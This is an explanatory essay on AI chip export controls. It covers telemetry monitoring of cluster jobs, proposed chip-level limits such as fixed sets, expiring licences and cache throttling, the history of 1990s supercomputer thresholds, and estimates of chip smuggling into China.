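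Perlmutter's readings also suggest a simple way to clear many scientists' jobs. Unlike the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's test, they show which arithmetic units a job uses. Cankur and colleagues found that 44% of jobs used only the 64-bit units. AI training hardly ever needs 64-bit arithmetic, so a monitor could pass these jobs with little risk. Another 18% used both 64-bit units and tensor cores, the matrix units that do most AI arithmetic. Those jobs would need a closer look, but some may be simulations, since the tensor cores on Perlmutter's A100s can also do 64-bit work.

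Other details of a shared machine make monitoring harder. Perlmutter records its GPU readings every ten seconds, which is too slow to follow a cycle that repeats every second. The readings are not labeled by job, so Cankur and colleagues had to match them with the scheduler's records by time and machine, which worked because each job had its machines to itself. Elsewhere, several people may share one chip. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* explains that some of its GPUs can be split into as many as seven parts for different users. A probe on the power cable would then record a chemist's simulation and a student's training run as one mixed signal, and an alarm could implicate both users.

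Faster readings are possible. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) collected telemetry every second from a large academic cluster, though some readings were not available on every type of GPU. A detector might therefore have less information about users of certain GPUs, often only because of the age of their university's equipment.

Someone with full control of a computer, such as a cluster's owner, can also reset or forge on-chip readings, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They instead gave the GPU test calculations and timed its answers, which reveals how busy it is without relying on its own counters. But a GPU can be busy with either rendering or training, and the tests use power and computing time that the owner has paid for.

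Researchers also lack labelled examples of ordinary scientific jobs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published more than two terabytes of logs from a university cluster, but only about two gigabytes were labelled by job type. All 3,430 labelled jobs were neural networks that the researchers had run themselves. To measure how often a monitor raises false alarms on real science, a university would have to label thousands of ordinary jobs by asking users what they ran or inspecting their programs.

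The same dataset suggests that telemetry is less private than it sounds. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because they exclude a model's weights and training data. But Tang and colleagues used one minute of similar readings to identify which of 26 network designs a job was running, with up to 93% accuracy. A monitor meant only to detect training could therefore also give its operator a good idea of which methods a research group is trying before the group publishes.

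## Can a chip be made to limit AI and leave other work alone?

Engineers have proposed several ways to make a chip much slower at large-scale AI than at games, rendering or simulation. None has yet passed a test on a full range of ordinary programs. If one did, governments could allow chips built that way to be sold without a licence, and artists and scientists could buy them without saying who they are or what they compute.

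Petrie (2024) notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that BIS has asked for technical mechanisms that could support its export controls. In the same year, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a report on hardware that might justify exempting chips from entry 3A090. One of their ideas is to limit which other chips a chip can work with.

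### Chips that work only in small groups

Under this proposal, called a fixed set, a chip communicates at full speed with a small group of other chips and very slowly with the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives example speeds of more than 400 gigabits per second inside the group and 1 megabit per second outside it. The goal is to make a large training run take perhaps 100 times as long.

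The slow links matter because groups that train one model together must keep combining their results. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and each group sends one 16-bit number per parameter, or 1.12 trillion bits in all:

At 400 gigabits per second: 1.12 trillion ÷ 400 billion ≈ 2.8 seconds

At 1 megabit per second: 1.12 trillion ÷ 1 million = 1.12 million seconds ≈ 13 days

If a run has 100,000 steps and the groups exchange results after each one, the exchanges would take about 3,500 years. Developers could cut that to about seven years by letting each group train alone for 500 steps between exchanges, and compressing the data would shorten it further. A milder limit of 100 megabits per second would add only 26 days, so the outside links have to be extremely slow for the restriction to work. For comparison, DeepSeek's H800s had links of about 400 gigabits per second between servers.

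The links between chips can slow training on large clusters even without a limit. *ChipLight* (2026) simulated the training of a 235-billion-parameter model on H100s. Training speed at first rose in proportion to the number of chips, but then hit a "communication wall", because each chip had less to calculate but still exchanged about the same amount of data.

A fixed set would not affect a workstation with one GPU, and an artist who uses two cards could buy them as a pair. Small AI projects, such as a student training a small language model on eight H100s, would still be possible. Those eight chips would need more than 13 years at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the proposed treaty's ban on training begins. Running very large models would be a problem, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and eight H100s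 have 640 gigabytes of memory in total.

It might be simpler to exempt consumer graphics cards, since the links between them are already slow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, so rules can focus on data centres. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) cites work suggesting that large-scale training on consumer chips may be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive, and considers retrofitting the chips if that happens. The two positions are compatible for scattered home computers, but an exemption is harder to justify for a warehouse full of gaming cards.

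### Which scientists and artists would lose from a fixed set?

Weather forecasters would be among the worst affected. Suppose a chip handles a block of atmosphere 256 cells long, 256 wide and 100 high. At every step it sends its neighbours ten 32-bit values for each cell in a border three cells wide, or about 98 megabits. The transfer takes a quarter of a millisecond at 400 gigabits per second, but 98 seconds if the neighbouring blocks are on chips outside the group. A one-day forecast with a step for every ten seconds of simulated time would then need almost ten days.

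Larger groups would help. MeteoSwiss used about a hundred accelerator cards in 2016, so a group of 100 might be enough for a national forecast. But 100 H100s could do a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 months. No group size allows big simulations while strictly limiting training, and nobody could build a machine like Alps out of small groups.

Molecular simulation would mostly be unaffected, because a typical job needs only one GPU. The effect on rendering is less clear, because each machine must load the scene before it can draw a frame. If the 1-megabit-per-second limit covered everything that enters the chip, a 20-gigabyte scene would take 44 hours to load. If it covered only direct links between chips, the scene would load normally, but an AI developer could send training data from one chip to another through the servers' main processors.

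One compromise would be to limit only how fast data leaves the chip. This would still slow AI training, because each group of chips must send out its results, but it would affect rendering less, because a renderer takes in a large scene and sends out a small picture. An uncompressed 4K image with three 16-bit colour values per pixel is about 400 megabits, so sending it at 1 megabit per second would take nearly seven minutes. An animator could accept that for a frame that took an hour to render, but not for a quick preview. Streaming games in 4K would be impossible, since it needs tens of megabits per second.

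If one chip in a group of eight failed, the owner would also need the manufacturer to add the replacement to the group before it could work with the other seven at full speed. A university that bought used chips from several sellers might find that none of them worked together at full speed.

### Licences that expire

Kulp and colleagues also discussed chips that stop working unless their owner keeps renewing a digital licence. Petrie set out to design the simplest version, known as offline licensing, using the chip's firmware (its built-in control software). In a typical scheme, the chip produces a random number and the owner sends it to the licence issuer. The issuer returns a licence that contains the number and a digital signature. The chip checks the signature and works until the licence runs out. The owner can carry the licence file to the machine, so the chip does not need a constant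 internet connection.

A later design by Petrie puts the check into the circuits themselves. Ansari describes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to switch off part of the chip's essential logic. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million transistors to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but each block is physically exposed.

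Licences make smuggled or stolen chips less useful, but they don't by themselves separate AI from other work, because an expired licence stops a film render as well as a training run. Regulators could also deliberately cut off a user by withholding the next licence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that disable themselves when their licence expires, or after tampering or an unauthorised move. A render service that changed buildings and forgot to report it could find its chips disabled.

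The damage to an honest user depends on how long the chip is off. Suppose the issuer's office is closed for a three-day holiday and a render farm of 100 machines, each drawing one frame an hour, cannot renew its licences. It loses 7,200 frames, or five minutes of film. A chemist can usually restart a simulation from the last saved point and lose only time. A weather service cannot make up for a missed storm warning, so it would need a second machine whose licence expires on a different date.

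Longer licences and a grace period would prevent most such failures, but they would give smugglers the same extra time. A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. The most useful version for artists would combine the two RAND ideas: a chip without a valid licence would still work at full speed alone but could no longer join a cluster. A lapse would then not affect a freelancer, though it would still disrupt a supercomputing centre.

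In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include both fixed sets and offline licences in a plan to halt dangerous AI training worldwide. They acknowledge that some of the hardware changes are not ready to use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers both this kind of enforcement hardware and devices that only let outsiders see how companies develop AI.

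### Slowing AI inside the chip

Another approach restricts the parts of a chip that language models depend on most, instead of the links. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two colleagues at Princeton University tested this by simulating an Nvidia A100. They wanted a way to slow an AI system that had started to behave dangerously, without shutting down the whole chip. A manufacturer could in principle make the same limits permanent in a chip for export.

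The researchers concentrated on two kinds of memory inside the chip. The L2 cache keeps recently used data close to all the cores, and shared memory is a smaller store inside each group of cores. They cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or made the cache's delay eight times as long, and measured how much performance fell when a language model processed a prompt and when it generated an answer.

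| Limit | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Slower L2 output | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory accesses at once | 63% | 17% |

An 80% loss means the work takes five times as long. When a model reads a prompt, it uses the same data many times, so a small cache forces the chip to fetch that data repeatedly from its main memory. When the model writes an answer, it spends much of its time waiting for data, so a longer delay slows it considerably. A limit that targets only reading or only writing leaves the other almost unaffected. The number of users the chip serves at once also matters, because answering many requests together makes writing behave more like reading. A chip designed to limit AI effectively would therefore need at least two of the limits.

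The extra circuits would be small. The limit that needs the most circuitry uses about 10,700 one-bit storage cells, on a chip with 54 billion transistors. The chip can switch on a limit in one clock cycle, and the slowest limit takes full effect after about 80,000 cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Ma and Forzani also tested other work by running six small programs from Nvidia's collection of programming examples, including scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three cache limits slowed all six far less than they slowed the language-model programs. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. Lower clock speeds also had broad effects, so the researchers left them out of their final four.

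The limit on shared memory slowed one program, FDTD3d, much more than the other five. FDTD3d updates a grid of cells in the same way as weather models and many fluid-flow and earthquake programs do, so it represents a large share of the work that scientists run on GPUs.

The cache results are encouraging for small graphics and science programs, but they do not show that a film renderer, a game or a full climate model would avoid a slowdown. An eighth of the A100's 40-megabyte cache is 5 megabytes, which may be enough for a small example program but not for a real one. Games may be especially sensitive. Nvidia gave the RTX 4060 Ti gaming card a 32-megabyte cache, eight times the size of its predecessor's, partly to make up for a narrower connection to main memory. With an eighth of that cache, the card would probably be slower in many games.

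The experiment also covered only inference. Training involves the same kind of large multiplications as reading a prompt, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too, but this would need to be tested separately. If the limits were not permanent, they would also need a trigger. If the trigger were a detector based on telemetry, a false alarm could slow a chemist's simulation because it looked like AI, rather than prompt a letter from an inspector.

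### A rule based on the chip's design

A chip with a slower cache or a chip in a fixed set would still need a licence today, because TPP does not depend on the cache or on links. To change that, BIS would have to either exempt such chips or measure something other than TPP.

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025), which shares a researcher with the throttling experiment, explores the second option. Ning and Wentzlaff first looked for the chip designs that would run language models fastest within the existing limits. Their best designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at reading prompts and 27% faster at writing answers, so a designer could gain a good deal of AI performance without breaking the rule.

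They then limited features of the chip's design as well as its arithmetic speed. This made AI performance much easier to predict, with a range of results up to 42.4 times narrower than under a limit on arithmetic speed alone. In a hypothetical case, if chips with the same arithmetic speed differed by 424 milliseconds on one task, the extra limits could reduce the difference to 10 milliseconds. A regulator could then set a threshold close to the performance it wanted to prevent, with less need for a safety margin that also restricts harmless chips.

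Ning and Wentzlaff argue that such rules could produce gaming chips that are inherently limited in AI, and could replace the test of whether a company designs or markets a chip for data centres. That would help rendering services and universities, because a rule based only on a chip's technical design would have little reason to treat the L4 more strictly than its gaming counterpart, the RTX 4070 Ti. However, the performance figures above all describe language models, so they are evidence that such a rule could limit AI, but they don't show that games would run well.

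Nvidia has already made a card of this general kind for China, the RTX 5090 D. Unlike the RTX 4090 D, it lost AI speed but little graphics performance. The cut was fairly small, though, and the card remained a capable AI chip.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent that ordinary buyers have experienced is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of gaming cards, and gamers struggled to find any. Mining meant repeating one calculation for a chance of a reward, so a card's income depended on how many attempts it made per second. In February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognised this calculation and cut its speed from about 50 million attempts per second to 25 million. In May it began adding the limiter to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. It sold separate cards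 with no video output for full-speed mining.

Games ran at normal speed with the limiter, so the only gamers who noticed it were those who also mined overnight to help pay for the card. It is less certain that the limiter made cards easier to buy. The RTX 3060 kept selling for well above its $329 list price in 2021, but chips were scarce worldwide, and miners were still using older cards without the limiter.

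The limiter did not hold for long. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit on the RTX 3060 by releasing a test version of its driver software. Miners had recovered much of the lost speed on other cards by that autumn and all of it by May 2022, about 15 months after the first limited card went on sale. The limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022.

Cryptocurrency mining was easier to limit than AI. Ethereum mining used one fixed calculation with an unusual pattern of memory use, and a miner who changed the calculation earned nothing. AI developers, however, can rewrite their programs. Some games also use small neural networks, so a limiter that slowed every neural network would slow those games. Exempting small networks would require a way to distinguish them from pieces of a large one.

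A limiter's failure would also be much more serious under an export rule. When miners got round Nvidia's limit, the company could keep selling the cards, and the main harm was that gamers faced more competition for them. If a government had let the same cards go abroad without a licence because of their limiter, it could not get them back. Data centres commonly keep accelerators for around five years, so an AI limiter that lasted only as long as Nvidia's would leave the chip unrestricted for most of its working life.

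## How long does a threshold stay on its target?

A fixed limit on computing speed can come to cover ordinary machines within a few years. The United States raised its export limit for powerful computers seven times between 1993 and 2002, nearly a thousandfold in all, because desktop computers and servers kept catching up with it. Today's limits on AI chips face the same growth in hardware. Better methods also let developers do more with the same chips, which gives regulators a reason to lower the limits while gaming cards are getting fast enough to approach them.

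### Supercomputer limits in the 1990s

The United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports in 1984. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how the two governments at first controlled a list of about ten machines by name, then switched in 1991 to a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS score from its hardware and adjusted it for the length of the numbers the computer processed.

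The new definition of a supercomputer lasted about two years. By mid-1993, according to Washington Monthly, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce chips that reached 200 MTOPS. A separate limit of 12.5 MTOPS matched the performance of a common PC with an Intel 486 chip, so many ordinary computers needed licences too. In February 1993, President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, whose workstations film artists used to create effects for *Jurassic Park*. An employee asked him to raise the supercomputer limit because the company's new workstations exceeded it.

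The table shows some of the later increases, as reported in McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) and by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. From 1996, the limits shown applied to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Hardware for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | New desktop and workstation chips in 1993: up to 200 |
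| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military buyers | Apple's Power Mac G4 in 1999: 2,469 |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military buyers from early 2000 | Intel server with eight processors, expected in 2000: 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters of ordinary parts: about 70,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 Intel Itanium chips: about 190,000 |

### The Power Mac G4

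Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer popular with designers, in August 1999. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists the computer's 400-megahertz processor at 2,469 MTOPS, above the 2,000 limit for military buyers. Apple used this in an advertisement in which tanks surrounded the computer and a narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon. AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, a chip for ordinary Windows PCs, also exceeded the limit that autumn, at 2,130 MTOPS.

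A design studio in Tel Aviv could still buy a G4, because civilian buyers needed a licence only for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, a threshold that had just risen to 12,300. But a 1997 law meant for supercomputers also applied to this desktop machine. The exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and the sale needed a licence if any of four departments objected within ten days. After delivery, officials had to check that the computer was where it should be.

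The White House had announced a higher notification level, 6,500 MTOPS, a month before Apple introduced the G4. Congress required a six-month wait before such a change took effect, so the old level stayed in force until early 2000. In January 2002 a Commerce official told Congress that about 700 of the inspections had still not been done, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence.

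### The PlayStation 2

Japan had a similar case in April 2000, a month after Sony released the PlayStation 2 there. The trade ministry classed the console and its memory card as general-purpose goods with possible military uses. Officials reportedly worried that the console's fast graphics hardware could help guide a missile. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth of such equipment out of Japan needed permission. The console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveller needed permission to take two abroad.

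Despite the control, Sony began selling the console in North America that October and in Europe in November, and eventually sold more than 150 million worldwide. In 2003 researchers at the University of Illinois linked about 70 of them into a small scientific cluster. The ministry was right that the hardware could do more than play games, but a permit requirement could hardly keep such a common product from a determined buyer.

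### A lower and an upper bound

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had proposed two bounds to avoid such cases after the Commerce and Defense departments asked them where a limit could still work.

The lower bound is the speed of the most powerful computer that sellers and governments can no longer track, or of the most powerful one the buyers' own country can build, whichever is faster. A limit below this bound burdens honest buyers without stopping the others. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through resellers. The researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its release, partly because its first owners would begin to resell it.

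The uses that worry the government determine the upper bound. Each use requires a minimum amount of computing power to be useful. For example, a code might have to be broken within a day, and a slower computer would produce the answer too late. The limit has to be below the lowest of the minimums that are still above the lower bound.

In mid-1995 the researchers put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of military research uses started at about 7,000 and a group of battlefield uses at about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have passed the test. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the minimums for both groups.

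The government set the civilian limit at 7,000. It set the military limit at 2,000, well below what the study considered controllable, and officials could not explain the lower figure when auditors asked, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). The G4 exceeded the military limit.

GAO also criticised the study for having no measurements to show that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Its estimate of how many units were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The study did not assess how well other countries could use the machines for military work, because the government had not collected the data. GAO's own survey suggested that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The lower bound is therefore partly a judgement about how much effort a government is willing to put into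 tracking.

### Clusters, and a limit raised too soon

A limit on single machines also fails if buyers can link several. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, although the limit for a single computer was 28,000. One of the clusters it pictured was at a research centre in India, a country to which the limit applied. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that clusters were easier to build than to run. A 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful computer.

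Opinion on the whole policy had shifted by then. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer still thought that hardware controls could work, but much less well than before. A later Pentagon report found that buyers could easily get round the MTOPS limits by late 1999 and recommended protecting military software instead, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001).

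Governments can also raise a limit too early. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS relied on a prediction that ten named companies would soon sell servers with 32 Itanium chips. GAO contacted all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys made such a server. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and the Commerce Department did not test it with a formal study. As a result, hardware that was still scarce could be freely exported to China and Russia.

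### The change of measure in 2006

By 2004 a typical new desktop computer scored 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the level that had complicated exports of the G4. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the score two years later. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that MTOPS gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap PC chips did quickly to handle sound and video. This could overstate a computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. The G4 had a unit for this kind of arithmetic.

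The new measure was adjusted peak performance, the 64-bit score that still applies to whole computers. It multiplies a processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, the type in traditional supercomputers, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers. For other processors it multiplies by 0.3. BIS set the limit at 0.75 weighted trillion operations per second, so the unweighted speeds were:

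Vector processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second

Other processors: 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second

A computer with ordinary processors could be three times as fast as a vector machine before it needed a licence. This moved the limit far above the performance of PCs. BIS expected a fast server chip of 2007 to score 0.0384, so a buyer could put 19 in one computer without a licence.

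The new measure lasted longer than the old one, but its limit still had to rise. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2016) records one increase, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rules for these computers again. The limit for most countries is now 70, about 93 times the original. A single V100 chip from 2017 scores 2.3 even with the lower weight, about three times the 2006 limit for a whole computer.

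Less prominent numbers can stay in the rules long after they are forgotten. In 2006 BIS admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a figure of 500 MTOPS in its procedures while it raised the main limit. Its anti-terrorism controls also had a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985, and BIS converted that limit into the new unit.

The 2006 change worked because nuclear weapons simulation needed fast 64-bit arithmetic, which PCs were slow at. BIS cannot fix total processing performance (TPP) the same way, because AI models depend on the arithmetic with shorter numbers that BIS stopped counting in 2006, and gaming cards are also good at that.

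### Do today's limits pass the test?

Gaming cards are very hard to control by the standards of the 1995 study. They are small, shops sell them to anyone, and a buyer can install one in minutes. The RTX 5080, with a TPP of about 3,600, clearly fits this description. The RTX 5090, at about 6,700, probably does too, although it costs more and fewer people buy it. The lower bound is therefore between 3,600 and 6,700, and the 4,800 threshold may already be too low for gaming cards.

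Nvidia has sold far more than several thousand data-centre chips, but they are easier to track because most go to a few large buyers, inside servers that need special power and cooling. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie argue that the 2023 thresholds covered the right chips, because Chinese buyers turned from legal workarounds to widespread smuggling. This shift is good evidence that the definition worked, but the scale of the smuggling also shows that data-centre chips can be only partly controlled.

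The upper bound is harder to find because many slow chips can do the work of a few fast ones. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992. If training such models counts as a worrying use, the limit for a single chip must be below about 5,000. But the lower bound may be as high as 6,700. In that case, no TPP limit can satisfy both bounds, and a rule has to separate the A100 from the RTX 5090 in some other way, such as by their memory or links to other chips.

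A limit on clusters can separate large training runs from personal use more easily than a limit on individual chips can. A workstation with two RTX 5090s has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 13,400. The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 had a TPP of about 32.4 million, more than 2,000 times as much. A limit could be almost anywhere between those figures without affecting gamers or freelance artists. Such a limit would not prevent harmful work that needs only one GPU, such as removing the safety training from a published model.

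### When would a mid-range card reach 4,800?

Nvidia's RTX 5070, released in March 2025 at $549, is a reasonable example of a mid-range card. It performs about 247 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 1,975. A mid-range successor would need 2.43 times the speed, or 1.28 doublings, to reach a TPP of 4,800. When that happens depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | RTX 5070's successors reach 4,800 |
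|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of data-centre chips | 1.43 years | Start of 2027 |
| 32-bit speed of data-centre chips | 1.67 years | Spring 2027 |
| TPP of top gaming cards, RTX 3090 to RTX 5090 | 2.8 years | Autumn 2028 |
| TPP of mid-range cards, RTX 3070 to RTX 5070 | 7.2 years | Mid-2034 |

The first two rates come from Del Sozzo and colleagues. The other two are based on cards from late 2020 and early 2025, and use a TPP of about 1,300 for the RTX 3070. All four assume steady growth, although new cards arrive in generations about two years apart.

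The data-centre rates are probably too fast for gaming cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that data-centre chips' release prices doubled about every five years, and a card that has to stay near $549 cannot improve by becoming more expensive. The RTX 50 cards were still Nvidia's current models in November 2026, so a date at the start of 2027 is very unlikely. The last estimate may be too slow, because it depends on only two cards and the RTX 5070 was a small improvement on its predecessor. A date around 2030 seems plausible, but the range is wide.

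Nvidia could also keep a card's AI speed just below the 4,800 threshold while improving its graphics, as it did with the RTX 5090 D.

A limit on memory would stay on its target longer than a limit on speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years, less than half as fast as 16-bit speed. If BIS set both kinds of limit at twice the level of a given chip, later chips would reach the speed limit in about 17 months and the memory limit in more than three years.

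### The same ability from fewer chips

Goodman and colleagues noticed in 1995 that the computing power needed for a given task tends to fall as programs improve. For language models it has fallen quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range was wide, from 5 to 14 months.

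Faster chips add to this effect. If chip speed doubles every 17.2 months, the number of new chips needed for a fixed ability halves in:

1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/17.2) ≈ 5.5 months

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed sets a limit of 16 H100s, which would need nearly seven years to perform the amount of computation at which its ban on large training runs applies. After two years of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same ability would take an eighth of the computation, or about ten months on the same chips. To keep the original safety margin, the treaty's members would have to cut the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to two. Five RTX 5090s would exceed that, so inspectors might have to visit small animation studios as well as data centres.

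Distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, can lower the requirement further. In DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a version that learned by its own trial and error solved 47.0%. At 4 bits per parameter, the distilled model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so it fits on an RTX 4090. Someone must first train the larger model, but once its answers are available, others can benefit from them without a large cluster.

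Developers can also use more computation when a model runs. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a similar competition with one attempt at each, and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. The attempts do not depend on one another, so separate cards can run them without fast links. This makes a room full of gaming cards more useful for AI than it was when training mattered most. If a regulator responds by lowering the limit on individual chips, the limit will affect gamers and artists sooner.

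### Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold chosen today is likely to miss dangerous models later and include harmless ones. Hooker was writing about thresholds for the computation used to train a model, such as the European Union's 10^25 operations, but much of her argument also applies to hardware.

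One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models soon outperformed, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text:

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

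The stronger model used about a fifth as much computation as the weaker one, so a threshold between the two figures would have covered only the weaker model. Hooker also objected that a count of training operations leaves out the quality of the data and any extra computation used when the model runs. The paper recommended thresholds that move over time, combined with other measures of risk.

### Reviews, moving limits and the largest users

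The simplest way to keep a threshold on target is to review it regularly. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, because governments tended to put reviews off until industry complained loudly enough. The European Union can update its 10^25 threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act contains no formula for doing so, and cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it periodically. By Ansari's figures, the computation used for leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about 20 months of growth.

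A schedule does not guarantee a good review. In the 1990s Congress required presidents to justify each increase in the threshold by describing the military uses it would permit and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. A review also has to examine both bounds, because industry has good data on what is widely sold but little reason to collect evidence about dangerous uses.

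A limit could instead move automatically with the best hardware. The 4,800 threshold was about 30% of the H100's TPP in 2023. If BIS had set the limit at 30% of the best Nvidia chip's TPP, the B300 would have raised it to about 17,000 in 2025. That would exempt every current gaming card, but also the H100. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival may accept the rival getting older chips, but one that fears a particular ability would need to know whether H100s are enough to produce it.

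The remaining option is to regulate only the largest users. Aarne and Petrie accept that better algorithms let small users do more, but point out that they also help the companies with the most chips. Those companies are likely to stay ahead, and could use their stronger models to develop defences before smaller users catch up. An agreement would then need to govern only the leading developers, and its members could renegotiate the cluster size it covered as evidence came in.

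This depends on defences arriving in time. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous even if a large company has a better model. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that small amounts of computing power might prove a serious threat, but they doubt that limiting new gaming cards would help much, because governments could not realistically recall the millions people already own.

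## Do the benefits justify the costs to other users?

US export controls have probably helped keep China's supply of AI chips well below America's, but the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. Nobody can say with confidence how much of either gap the controls caused. There is also no estimate of what the rules cost studios, laboratories and others they were not meant to affect.

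### How much computing power China has

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. The controls explain only part of the difference. Brookings, a Washington think tank, attributes the computing shortage at Chinese AI companies partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or less than $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

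Much of China's hardware arrived despite the controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and news investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

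Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found a bigger mismatch for Taiwan, with China reporting 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where a server goes next, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures.

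These records also include ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contained AI chips because those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000. They estimate that the trade was worth at least about $11 billion in 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip market, but the customs figures are public.

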